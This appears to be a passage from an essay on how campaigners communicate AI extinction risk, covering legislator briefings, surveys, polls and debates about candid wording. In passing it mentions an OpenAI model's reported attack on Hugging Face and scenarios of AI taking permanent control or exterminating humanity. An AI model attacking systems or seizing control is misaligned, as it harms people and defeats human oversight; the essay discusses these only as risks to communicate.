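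By mid-May 2025, García Martínez had briefed more than 70 legislators, and one in three of those she met had publicly supported the campaign. Her second account, *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (García Martínez, 2026), covers 140 introductory briefings between September 2024 and February 2026. Legislators attended 126 of them, and the other 14 were with staff only. Of the whole group, 42% were members of the House of Commons, 35% of the House of Lords and 22% of the Scottish, Welsh or Northern Irish legislatures. By February 2026, more than 100 legislators had supported the campaign.

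These numbers show that the staffers and MPs who first saw ControlAI's statement were wrong to warn that nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction". García Martínez admits that she sometimes believed them. They misjudged what other people would accept, much as the betting markets misjudged which causes Britons would prefer.

It is less clear what the supporters endorsed. The first sentence of the campaign statement reports that Nobel Prize winners, AI scientists and company heads have called the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. The statement then praises specialised AI for its benefits to medicine and growth, warns that superintelligent systems "would compromise national and global security", and asks the government to keep its promise of binding regulation. A legislator who doubted that AI could kill everyone could honestly sign all of this, since the sentence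 about extinction only reports what others have said. Some may have signed mainly because of national security.

An assessment from May 2026 gives a higher success rate. lgonza (2026) and a co-author count 125 supporters after more than 160 meetings, and estimate that about 48.5% of the politicians who did not already support the campaign signed after a meeting. The estimate excludes people who signed by email or before their meeting started. Neither writer is on ControlAI's staff, but the assessment is not fully independent. Both belong to Torchbearer Community, which collaborates with ControlAI and which some ControlAI staff helped to found. ControlAI also supplied much of the data and could comment on a draft. The writers declare the conflict of interest.

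Selection probably raises the figure. ControlAI wrote to many legislators, and those who agreed to a 45-minute meeting about AI risk were presumably more interested than those who never replied. García Martínez also began by looking for legislators interested in AI, before she found that writing to strangers worked better than she expected.

The supporters also did not decide independently of each other. García Martínez describes the first ten as the hardest to win. After 40 or 50 had signed, they began introducing her to colleagues, who found it easier to join once people they trusted had. The rise from one in three to nearly one in two may reflect the growing list of supporters, practice, or a year of news about AI. A nearer harm may also have helped this campaign about extinction. García Martínez thinks that deepfakes, especially sexualised images, made some legislators doubt whether existing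 law was adequate.

lgonza and the co-author do compare ControlAI with eight other British campaigns. ControlAI gained supporters at a rate of about 94 a year, while Zero Hour, a climate campaign, gained about 45. But these campaigns differed in their subjects, methods and demands, so the comparison is about speed of recruitment and not about the word "extinction". A comparison group would consist of similar legislators who heard an equally good briefing that began with jobs or deepfakes. Perhaps half of them would have signed a call for regulation too.

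On 18 March 2026 a cross-party group of MPs, including some of ControlAI's supporters, proposed an amendment that would let a minister order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency. It defines an emergency in terms of large-scale damage to infrastructure, national security or human life. A law can cover extinction without naming it, as California's definition of catastrophic risk does, so a bill need not include the word that persuades legislators to support it.

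García Martínez learned that a warning alone can also leave legislators unsure how to act. One stopped her halfway through an explanation to ask what they could do about it, and she now mentions practical steps earlier in the conversation. Nearer harms have one advantage over extinction here, because politicians already know what to do about a bus service or a dangerous product.

### An hour with an interested audience

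In a 45-minute briefing, the legislators could ask what they called "silly questions", while respondents to the MaxDiff survey saw one sentence beside three others. A message about extinction could easily do badly in the survey and well in a briefing. The survey at Soares's Harvard talk of March 2026 offers some evidence about longer explanations, since the whole event lasted about an hour.

Kestin and Soares could match the before and after answers of 89 of the roughly 180 people who came. The average estimate of the chance of extinction or severe and permanent disempowerment rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, a smaller change than in the median. Most of the 89 people (54) did not change their answer, while 29 raised it and six lowered it.

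| How much people had heard about the risk before | Number of people | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

Newcomers' views changed the most, which is encouraging for anyone who wants to explain the danger plainly to people who haven't heard about it. We would expect the same from any competent talk, since people who already know the arguments have less to learn. The fall among self-described experts came from two people, too few to conclude much from.

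Nearly half of the 89 respondents said they had already heard a great deal about the subject or knew it at an expert level, and only one had heard nothing. Before the talk, 93% already agreed with the 2023 statement. Afterwards 96% did, and the share who agreed strongly rose from 73% to 85%. The survey can't show how many people were put off by the title of Soares's book, because they weren't there to answer.

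The study also had no control group and did not follow up with participants, and Soares was one of its two authors. The results do show that an interested audience can spend an hour on extinction without becoming defensive, the reaction terror management theory might predict. Whether people who came to hear about something else would respond the same way is unknown.

### Does extinction crowd out present harms?

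People who care most about present harms object to leading with extinction for a different reason. They fear that dramatic predictions distract the public from problems such as biased software, false information and lost jobs. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this fear in three experiments with 10,800 people.

The first experiment, in February 2024, had 3,000 participants in the United States. The second, in May, had 1,500 in the United States and 1,500 in Britain, and the third, in June, had 4,800 in the United States. Participants were randomly assigned to see five news headlines about AI as a threat to humanity, five about its immediate harms, five about its benefits, or none. Hoes and Gilardi took the headlines and the short texts below them from real articles and had ChatGPT rewrite them in the style of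 the *New York Times* so that they differed in content but not in tone.

The extinction headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. These modest increases count against the idea that people simply block out a warning about death. The evidence was weaker on a ten-point scale.

The next table shows what the same headlines did to people's views of immediate harms.

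| Rating of immediate harms | First test | Repeat in the third experiment |
|---|---|---|
| How capable AI is of causing them (1 to 5) | +0.18 | +0.12 |
| How likely they are within ten years (1 to 10) | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| How large their impact would be (1 to 10) | −0.42 | +0.11 |

If extinction distracted people from immediate harms, the numbers would be negative, and only one of them is. That result needs care. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and with so many tests, three or four would look significant at the usual 5% level by luck alone:

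69 × 0.05 = 3.45

After they corrected for this, the fall of 0.42 just missed significance, and it did not appear again in the larger third experiment. Of the six changes in the table, only the rise of 0.18 remained clearly significant. The results therefore show no consistent sign of distraction, although a small effect on how seriously people take immediate harms remains possible.

Campaigners can therefore talk about extinction without much fear of making individual listeners care less about bias or jobs. But the result doesn't show that extinction is the better opening. In every group, participants thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so. They rated the potential impact of the two about equally, which is surprising because one of them is the end of humanity. Gilardi concludes that people are "much more worried about present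 risks" in *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, the University of Zurich's press release on the study. Trippenbach and colleagues could quote that in support of their strategy.

The experiments also did not test whether either message leads to lasting belief or political action. People read a few headlines and answered questions straight away. Hoes and Gilardi asked some participants about supporting and signing a petition for responsible AI, but the published article focuses on the ratings of capability, likelihood and impact. The participants came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. They were balanced by ideology and gender but were not a representative sample.

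The experiments also cannot rule out distraction in institutions. Even if readers and voters can worry about two things at once, newspapers have limited space and regulators have limited budgets. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, makes this point about Hoes and Gilardi's experiments and lists funding, expertise and regulatory attention among the questions their work leaves open.

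### Starting near and ending with catastrophe

A speaker can also cover both, starting with nearer harms. Engagious recommended this after its focus groups in July and August 2026. Its script began with present problems, including jobs, data centres, harm to children and privacy. It then moved to the OpenAI model's attack on Hugging Face, then to future catastrophes, and ended with specific laws.

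The researchers had expected people who agreed about present problems to be more willing to believe in future ones, but in July that agreement was not enough. The first script supported its warnings of catastrophe by naming Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who all run AI companies. Liberals found that fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. The more persuasive August script replaced the three names with the Hugging Face story. Most participants had not heard of the incident, and many were horrified.

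This seems to conflict with ControlAI's experience, since García Martínez also relies on the heads of AI companies. But her list includes scientists who have less to gain, she has time to answer the objection about hype, and British legislators may respect different people than American conservatives do. The safest lesson is that speakers should choose authorities their audience trusts and have a real event to point to.

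The July groups also supported all six proposed policies whether or not they worried about catastrophe. The policies included government testing of AI systems, mandatory incident reports and a way to switch AI off in a crisis. If this holds for the wider public, campaigners may not need to settle the argument about extinction to win support for those measures. Conservatives preferred specific rules to "more regulation" in general. A ban on superintelligence was not among the six, and people who saw no danger of catastrophe would have much less reason to support one.

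Focus groups are small, and their members influence each other. Engagious also did not test the reverse order, so a script that opened with Hugging Face and extinction might have done just as well. It is a separate question whether opening with jobs is candid when extinction is the real worry.

### Opinion after the autumn of 2026

Trippenbach and colleagues wrote before the warnings of September 2026. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September and accused Anthropic and OpenAI of acting irresponsibly. Days later, a senior safety researcher put the chance that AI would kill everyone within ten years at more than one in ten, according to the blog essay *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (SmarterArticles, 2026). News organisations around the world reported the estimate.

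Polls soon showed widespread concern. On 16 September, Common Dreams published *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026). Two days later, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported that most Americans worried about AI models acting on their own to harm people, and that the public wanted to slow development but not stop it. At the end of the month, the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found 73% very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival.

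Comparing these figures with earlier ones may not show that the warnings worked. In 2023 YouGov asked 20,810 Americans how concerned they were that AI would end the human race. The SmarterArticles essay cites a Yahoo News survey from October 2025, and *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports a poll of 3,008 registered voters from late May and early June 2026.

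| Date | What people said | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | They were very or somewhat concerned that AI would end the human race | 46% |
| October 2025 | AI was very or somewhat likely to destroy humanity | 53% |
| May–June 2026 | Humanity was likely to go extinct because of AI | 27% |
| September 2026 | They were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival | 73% |

The four questions differ too much to show a trend, and public belief in extinction probably did not halve between October 2025 and the following June, then nearly triple by September. People can be concerned about something they think unlikely, and "could potentially threaten" is a weaker claim than "will end". The 2026 spring poll also covered only registered voters. The table therefore can't show how much of the 73% was new.

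YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* compares answers to the same question over time. The share of liberals who were concerned about AI ending humanity rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% by September 2026, while the share of conservatives barely changed, from 45% to 44%. Concern therefore grew in a large part of the public while the warnings were spreading, which is evidence against the claim that people cannot take in such a warning. But better AI, other bad news and political changes over those three years may explain much of the rise, and polls cannot separate their effects from that of the warnings.

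In 2023, concern about extinction was about equally common among Democrats and Republicans. In a poll of 18 to 21 September, 53% of Democrats called the risks of AI very serious, compared with 29% of Republicans (YouGov, *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly*, 2026). If extinction comes to sound like a liberal worry, campaigners may find it harder to raise with conservatives, whatever words they use.

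People also still worry about nearer harms. Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, report an October poll in which about eight in ten Americans said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. About as many said the same about protecting workers. A truck driver in Minnesota told them that his main concern was job losses, including his own, and that he could picture self-driving trucks on the motorway day and night. Jobs ranked well above existential risk in the MaxDiff survey, but those respondents had to choose. When people can call both important, most do. Keeping AI under human control is a broader aim than preventing extinction, though, and people may support it with smaller dangers in mind.

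When Quinnipiac asked which worried people more, 52% chose harm by humans using AI and 33% chose harm by AI agents acting on their own. A campaigner who wants to open with a catastrophe might therefore do better to describe a pandemic that someone engineers with AI than an AI that escapes control. But that opening would misrepresent the views of a campaigner who mainly fears AI escaping control.

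It is also easier to make people concerned about AI than to make them treat it as a priority. In Jain's poll, 27% of voters thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. More than nine in ten of those who expected extinction left AI off their list. This supports Trippenbach and colleagues' argument better than their own survey does, because the argument was about what voters push politicians to do. But Jain's poll took place three months before Coxon's resignation, and pollsters in September and October did not ask people to rank AI against other issues.

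The SmarterArticles essay argues that people still have not acted on the belief, noting that they go on using chatbots. That is weak evidence of indifference, because someone can find a chatbot useful and still want the government to restrain the company that makes it, just as drivers can support speed limits. In the Quinnipiac poll, 86% wanted AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development. The claim that extinction warnings leave the public unconcerned no longer fits the polls, at least for liberals. Repeating Jain's question about the two most important issues would make it clearer whether the warnings can change how people vote.

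## When a choice of words misleads

A campaigner might fear that AI will escape human control but talk about engineered pandemics because more people worry about misuse. The campaigner could say only true things and still mislead the audience about what he or she fears. The campaigner could reply that speakers ought to choose words by their effect on listeners, which is partly right.

### From accurate words to true beliefs

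The argument for choosing words by their effect has three premises.

1. An accurate term can leave a false belief, as "genomics" did among the Dutch respondents.
2. Another term can leave a truer belief, even if experts consider it less exact, as "global warming" did.
3. Speakers who want to inform people are responsible for the beliefs they can foresee leaving, and not only for whether each word is correct.

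A speaker should judge a term by what it leads the audience to believe. A specialist who knows that the audience connects "advanced biotechnology" with GM food can't defend the phrase just by pointing out that it is accurate.

The third premise covers only the misreadings a speaker can foresee. It is the easiest premise to dispute, because someone who addresses thousands of strangers can't prevent every misreading, but a campaigner who has tested a phrase can foresee many of them.

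The argument stops working when "effect" comes to mean support. Suppose a campaigner tests two accurate terms on 100 people each, with these invented results:

| Term | Understood the danger correctly | Supported the bill |
|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 40 |
| B | 30 | 55 |

The three premises favour term A. To justify term B, the campaigner must also assume that gaining 15 more supporters is worth leaving 30 more people with a false belief. Some people might accept that in an emergency, but they would then be defending misleading people for a good cause. If listeners understood both terms equally well, using the more popular one would be acceptable.

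### Alexander and MacAskill on "longtermism"

In 2022 two well-known supporters of effective altruism disagreed about how to introduce their concerns to outsiders. In *“Long-Termism” vs. “Existential Risk”*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2022) preferred to talk about existential risk. The philosopher William MacAskill, who was about to publish a book on longtermism, replied in the comments.

Alexander pointed out that AI or a pandemic might kill people who are alive now. A listener who hears that "you and everyone you know might die" can care without any philosophy. If the argument starts with people in the year 30,000, listeners may object that we owe those people nothing, or that we can't predict how our actions will affect them. Alexander wanted people to argue instead about whether the danger is real.

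He believed the switch would rarely change what anyone should do, and made up a case to show how contrived an exception would have to be. One option certainly saves a billion people from poverty, which he assumed to be 10% as bad as death. The other has a 1% chance of preventing a war that would kill ten billion. Counting only people alive today, the two are equal:

1 billion × 10% = 100 million

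10 billion × 1% = 100 million

A longtermist would choose to prevent the war, because the war would also keep all future generations from being born. Alexander doubted that anyone would ever face such a choice. He also thought philosophers who really are motivated by longtermism should say so.

MacAskill wanted to promote several versions of both ideas and see which caught on. He thought it was hard to predict which message would work, since the best one for a conversation might fail in a tweet. He leaned towards "longtermism", mainly because it was closer to what he fundamentally believed. He also guessed that it might be the more appealing of the two, although it came last in Rethink Priorities' later tests.

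He was nervous about promoting a means instead of a goal. Someone who wants to spare animals might tell people to eat less meat for their health. Those people may then replace beef with chicken, and since chickens are much smaller than cows, more animals could suffer. Similarly, people who hear only that AI might kill them could decide that the risk is small compared with what AI could do for them personally, and want companies to build it faster. If AI progress slowed, people who had joined the campaign out of fear for their own lives might leave, and the campaigners who recruited them might get a bad reputation.

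MacAskill listed dangers that a campaign about existential risk would miss. His strongest example was that people might solve the alignment problem and then use AI to lock in bad values for ever. But this could well be an existential risk by Bostrom's definition, so both men were using the term in roughly the narrow sense that the public hears.

MacAskill called the messages "memes" and said they should be ones "that we believe". But one commenter found the word off-putting and uncooperative, as if the aim were to "trick people into believing in something" rather than give them arguments. The commenter associated memes with ideas that spread because they are fun and flattering, whether or not they are true. That seems a little unfair to MacAskill, who had ruled out messages he didn't believe. But to "see which ones catch on" is to measure popularity, and a phrase can catch on because people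 misread it.

Another commenter suggested being open about both the philosophy and the danger. A speaker could say, "I care most about future generations, but this could also kill you." Alexander's listeners would still have a reason to care that needs no philosophy, and they would not be surprised later by the speaker's motives.

### Would the listener feel misled?

Speakers can check their wording by asking whether a listener who learned their full view would feel misled. Messinger and Critch proposed a similar "onion test" for honesty, in which each layer of what a person or organisation reveals may hide what is underneath but must not mislead people about it. Someone who says "I keep my health private" passes if they later mention having gout but, in Messinger and Critch's view, fails if they turn out to run a cocaine business, because nobody could have guessed what kind of secret it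 was.

A reader objected to the cocaine example because everyone expects criminals to keep quiet about their crimes. Messinger and Critch do allow for expectations, which also matter for public warnings. Although nobody expects a two-minute interview to contain everything the speaker believes, most people expect a speaker who describes a danger to say so if they privately fear something far worse.

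People can be surprised without having been misled. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) describes an online panic in September, when millions of people learned that leading AI researchers routinely estimate the odds of human extinction. Many of those researchers had been warning about it in public for years, so the shock alone doesn't show that anyone hid anything. A speaker is at fault when their own words, or an omission they could easily have corrected, give a false impression. This test covers only candour, so someone who sincerely believes a wild exaggeration will pass it.

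### Speaking only of jobs

A campaigner may work on AI because of extinction risk but speak only about jobs, perhaps after seeing that jobs messages did well in the MaxDiff survey. If the facts about jobs are right, the audience has learned something true. Campaigners also don't owe everyone an account of their motives, just as a doctor who campaigns against smoking because her father died of lung cancer can leave him out of her speeches.

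Unlike the doctor's audience, the AI campaigner's audience doesn't already know which danger the speaker is most worried about, so it may judge policies by the wrong standard. A union leader who supported a bill in order to protect workers might feel used after learning that the campaigner considered unemployment a minor problem and had written the bill to restrain superintelligence.

Nate Soares (2025) gives a similar example in *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*. He objects when someone who thinks superintelligence is the pressing danger says only that we can all agree it would be bad if AI helped terrorists make bioweapons. He suspects that listeners notice. He had advised friends who helped draft SB 1047, an earlier California AI bill, to be much more explicit about extinction. In his summary, the bill more or less required companies to file annual safety reports. Politicians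 discussed such regulation as a burden on an ordinary industry, which Soares thinks was reasonable because people who believed everyone was going to die would hardly ask for annual reports.

One of the bill's drafters drew the opposite conclusion, that the bill had been slightly too controversial and might have survived if they had watered it down further. Soares admits that the bill's failure is consistent with both views, so it can't settle which message works better. Whether the milder message was candid is a separate question that depends on what the drafters believed.

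The campaigner can pass the test and keep the jobs message by saying, "My biggest fear is that AI could kill everyone, but you don't have to share it to want protection for workers," which takes a few seconds. Soares recommends a similar approach to senators who disagree: state the belief, offer to explain it, and work together where interests overlap. A speaker who starts with jobs and then raises extinction is also being candid, as long as the audience hears the second part.

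### Saying "everyone" when you mean "control"

Now take a speaker who says that AI will kill everyone but thinks permanent loss of power more likely. Suppose she puts the chance that AI takes control for good at 30%, and the chance that it then kills every human at 40%. Her full view, with these invented numbers, is:

chance that AI takes control and kills everyone = 0.30 × 0.40 = 12%

chance that AI takes control and some people survive = 0.30 × 0.60 = 18%

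"AI will kill everyone" presents a 12% chance as a certainty. "AI could kill everyone" is true, but it leaves out the outcome she considers more likely. "AI could take control from us permanently, and it might kill everyone" covers both.

Yudkowsky and Soares have faced a complaint of this kind about the phrase "kill literally everyone". In an online discussion, one critic argued that an AI takeover would probably not kill literally everyone, though it might well kill a billion people or more. An AI that cared about humans even slightly might spare some of them, since this would take few resources, or an AI might keep some for trade. The critic thought Yudkowsky and Soares would concede this if pressed, and accused people who use the phrase of giving up some accuracy for convenience.

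The critic also quoted Soares as being somewhat persuaded that omitting one strange alternative, in which an AI stores human minds and runs them later, could mislead people. Most listeners would probably not feel cheated if they learned that a speaker had left this out, but they might if the speaker privately expected hundreds of millions of people to live on under AI rule.

Yudkowsky and Soares may consider the difference unimportant because humanity loses its future either way, but some of their listeners will disagree. A person who mostly wants her children to live might accept a much higher risk of an AI government that treats people well than of one that kills them. A speaker has no right to decide for her that the difference is unimportant by choosing the more dramatic verb.

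In September 2026 Paul Christiano, a former head of safety at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, described the two outcomes separately. According to The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it*, he warned of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control, and added that most people could die. Saying "most" may have meant giving up a punchier headline, but people who learn more about his view are unlikely to feel that the word deceived them.

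### "Catastrophic" at Anthropic

The opposite complaint is that a mild word can hide an extreme fear. Critics have accused Anthropic of saying "catastrophic risk" when it means extinction. Around 2024, one critic searched the websites of the company and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, and reported that neither used the word "extinction". The critic pointed out that most readers would count far smaller events as catastrophes. Others replied that Amodei had mentioned existential risk in written testimony to Congress and had signed the 2023 statement on extinction.

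Anthropic's more recent documents do name the larger danger. A footnote in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), whose current version took effect on 8 July, explains that "catastrophic risk" refers to the most severe potential harms, such as "existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems". It adds that the company uses the term in its plain meaning, not as California's SB 53 defines it. In January, Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology* described several ways an AI might come to exterminate humanity. For instance, it might decide that people deserve to die for eating animals, or that it is playing a video game and has to defeat all the other players.

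Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that Anthropic's October share prospectus warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". The warning is weaker evidence of candour, because companies that sell shares have to disclose their risks. Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, counted 93 pages of risks in the 335-page prospectus.

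The charge that Anthropic never mentions extinction is therefore out of date. The company also has a good reason to use a wider term in its policy, which covers more than extinction. Another footnote, on chemical and biological weapons, describes harm comparable to Covid-19 or worse, and "extinction risk" would be the wrong name for that. But a reader who sees only that footnote will picture a disaster like one humanity has already survived.

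Rob Bensinger, who works on communications at MIRI but was giving his own opinion, makes a better version of the complaint. He accepts that Anthropic's publications contain frightening passages. But he thinks critics should judge the company by its average statement, giving more weight to those it works hardest to publicize, and asks whether an uninformed person would learn from these how dangerous the situation is. Alexander had defended Amodei for saying there was a 25% chance that "things go really, really badly". Bensinger answered that hardly anyone outside the field knows what that means, and that Amodei gave the number only when an interviewer asked for it.

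Bensinger also quotes Amodei telling lawmakers that long-term risks are "abstract and distant" and that it may be best to approach them through more immediate ones. In his January essay, Amodei wrote that powerful AI could be one to two years away. A legislator who had relied on the first description would have good reason to feel misled, unless Amodei had changed his mind in between.

Anthropic can fairly reply that its leaders don't hold MIRI's view. Amodei doesn't think AI is bound to turn on people, or even that general arguments make this probable, and he thinks the odds are good if people act carefully. In his view, a banner saying doom is likely would mislead. Anthropic's staff can also speak plainly in public. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science team, wrote in September that his colleagues earnestly believe AI could kill all humans. He also called the risk from current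 models low, according to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*.

Nobody seems to have measured the average that Bensinger describes. Researchers could show people Anthropic's most visited pages and ask them what the company thinks is the worst possible outcome. They could then show the same people Hubinger's post and ask whether they feel misled. Until someone does this, the fairest conclusion is that Anthropic discloses the danger but often leaves readers to look for it.

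### Bluntness as honesty and as strategy

In its 2024 communications strategy, MIRI describes its approach as simply telling the truth as it knows it, and gives three reasons. First, many people at other organisations agree with MIRI in private but use "the watered-down version of the message" in public, so somebody needs to be candid. Second, audiences can tell when someone is manipulating them. Third, MIRI wants governments to shut down frontier AI development worldwide, and thinks they will do so only if policymakers understand that they and their children could die.

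The last two reasons are about effect. MIRI writes that it communicates this way because it thinks doing so gives it the best chance of success. The approach can still be honest, since the effect MIRI wants depends on listeners understanding what it believes. However, someone who is blunt only because bluntness works has no reason to stay blunt if it stops working.

Soares's evidence that speaking frankly about the danger of AI works comes mainly from praise for his and Yudkowsky's book before publication. They approached about seven national security professionals. Five praised it strongly, one gave qualified support and one had no time. But most elected officials and most people working in AI declined to comment, and none of the members of Congress who praised the book privately would endorse it publicly. Soares also describes a dinner where the other guests dared to mention only Iranian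 nuclear material to an elected official, who replied that superintelligence wiping everyone out, perhaps starting within three years, was a bigger worry. The story illustrates needless caution, but one politician's reply is limited evidence of what others think.

The argument from honesty doesn't depend on any of this. Soares asks whether speakers have communicated what they see as the core of the situation and how dire they think it is. Speakers can do this without being as alarmed as he is. A commenter who rejects "if anyone builds it, everyone dies" agreed with him that people should work out what they do believe and state it without embarrassment. For the commenter, that might be that the threat is real and society should do more about it.

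### When restraint is candid

Speakers who overstate a danger can lose the trust they need for the next warning. In a television interview, Jacob Coxon said that humanity might not be here in five years. The AI critic Marcus (2026) responded in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*. He accepts that AI has real risks, but thinks constant talk about the end of the world has made things worse. If people are still alive in 2031, Coxon's statement will not have been wrong, because it included the word "might", but many viewers will remember it as a failed prediction.

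Amodei argues for restraint on political grounds. He thinks some of the least sensible voices became the most prominent in 2023 and 2024, using "off-putting language reminiscent of religion or science fiction" and demanding extreme measures without enough evidence. He believes this made a backlash inevitable. The blogger Zvi, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, complained that Amodei was attacking anyone who spoke too plainly. Amodei's own essay discusses extermination quite plainly, but a speaker who fears being called a doomer may well avoid the subject.

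A listener may also reject a true warning because of its form or who gives it. Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) and Serazio's *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* (2026) share the suspicion of hype that García Martínez encountered among legislators. That suspicion is a reason to look for independent evidence, but a company can profit from a true warning. A commentary in Fortune (2026) suggests that Anthropic's talk of "catastrophic risk" sounds like diligence to engineers and investors, who were probably inclined to trust the company already, and may simply lead other people to associate the danger with the company.

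Understatement can fail in the same way. A commenter on Soares's essay observed that people are often told to worry about something very unlikely because it would be so terrible, and have learned to ignore such claims. Soares thinks speakers who consider the danger substantial do a lot of damage when they fall back on that argument. They make their warning easier to dismiss, and they misrepresent their own view.

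Speaking with restraint is therefore different from holding back content. Soares himself says that by courage he means naming the problem plainly, and that one can do so politely. Speakers who think the chance of extinction is 10% can leave out killer robots, admit uncertainty and speak quietly, as long as they tell the audience that the chance is "about one in ten".
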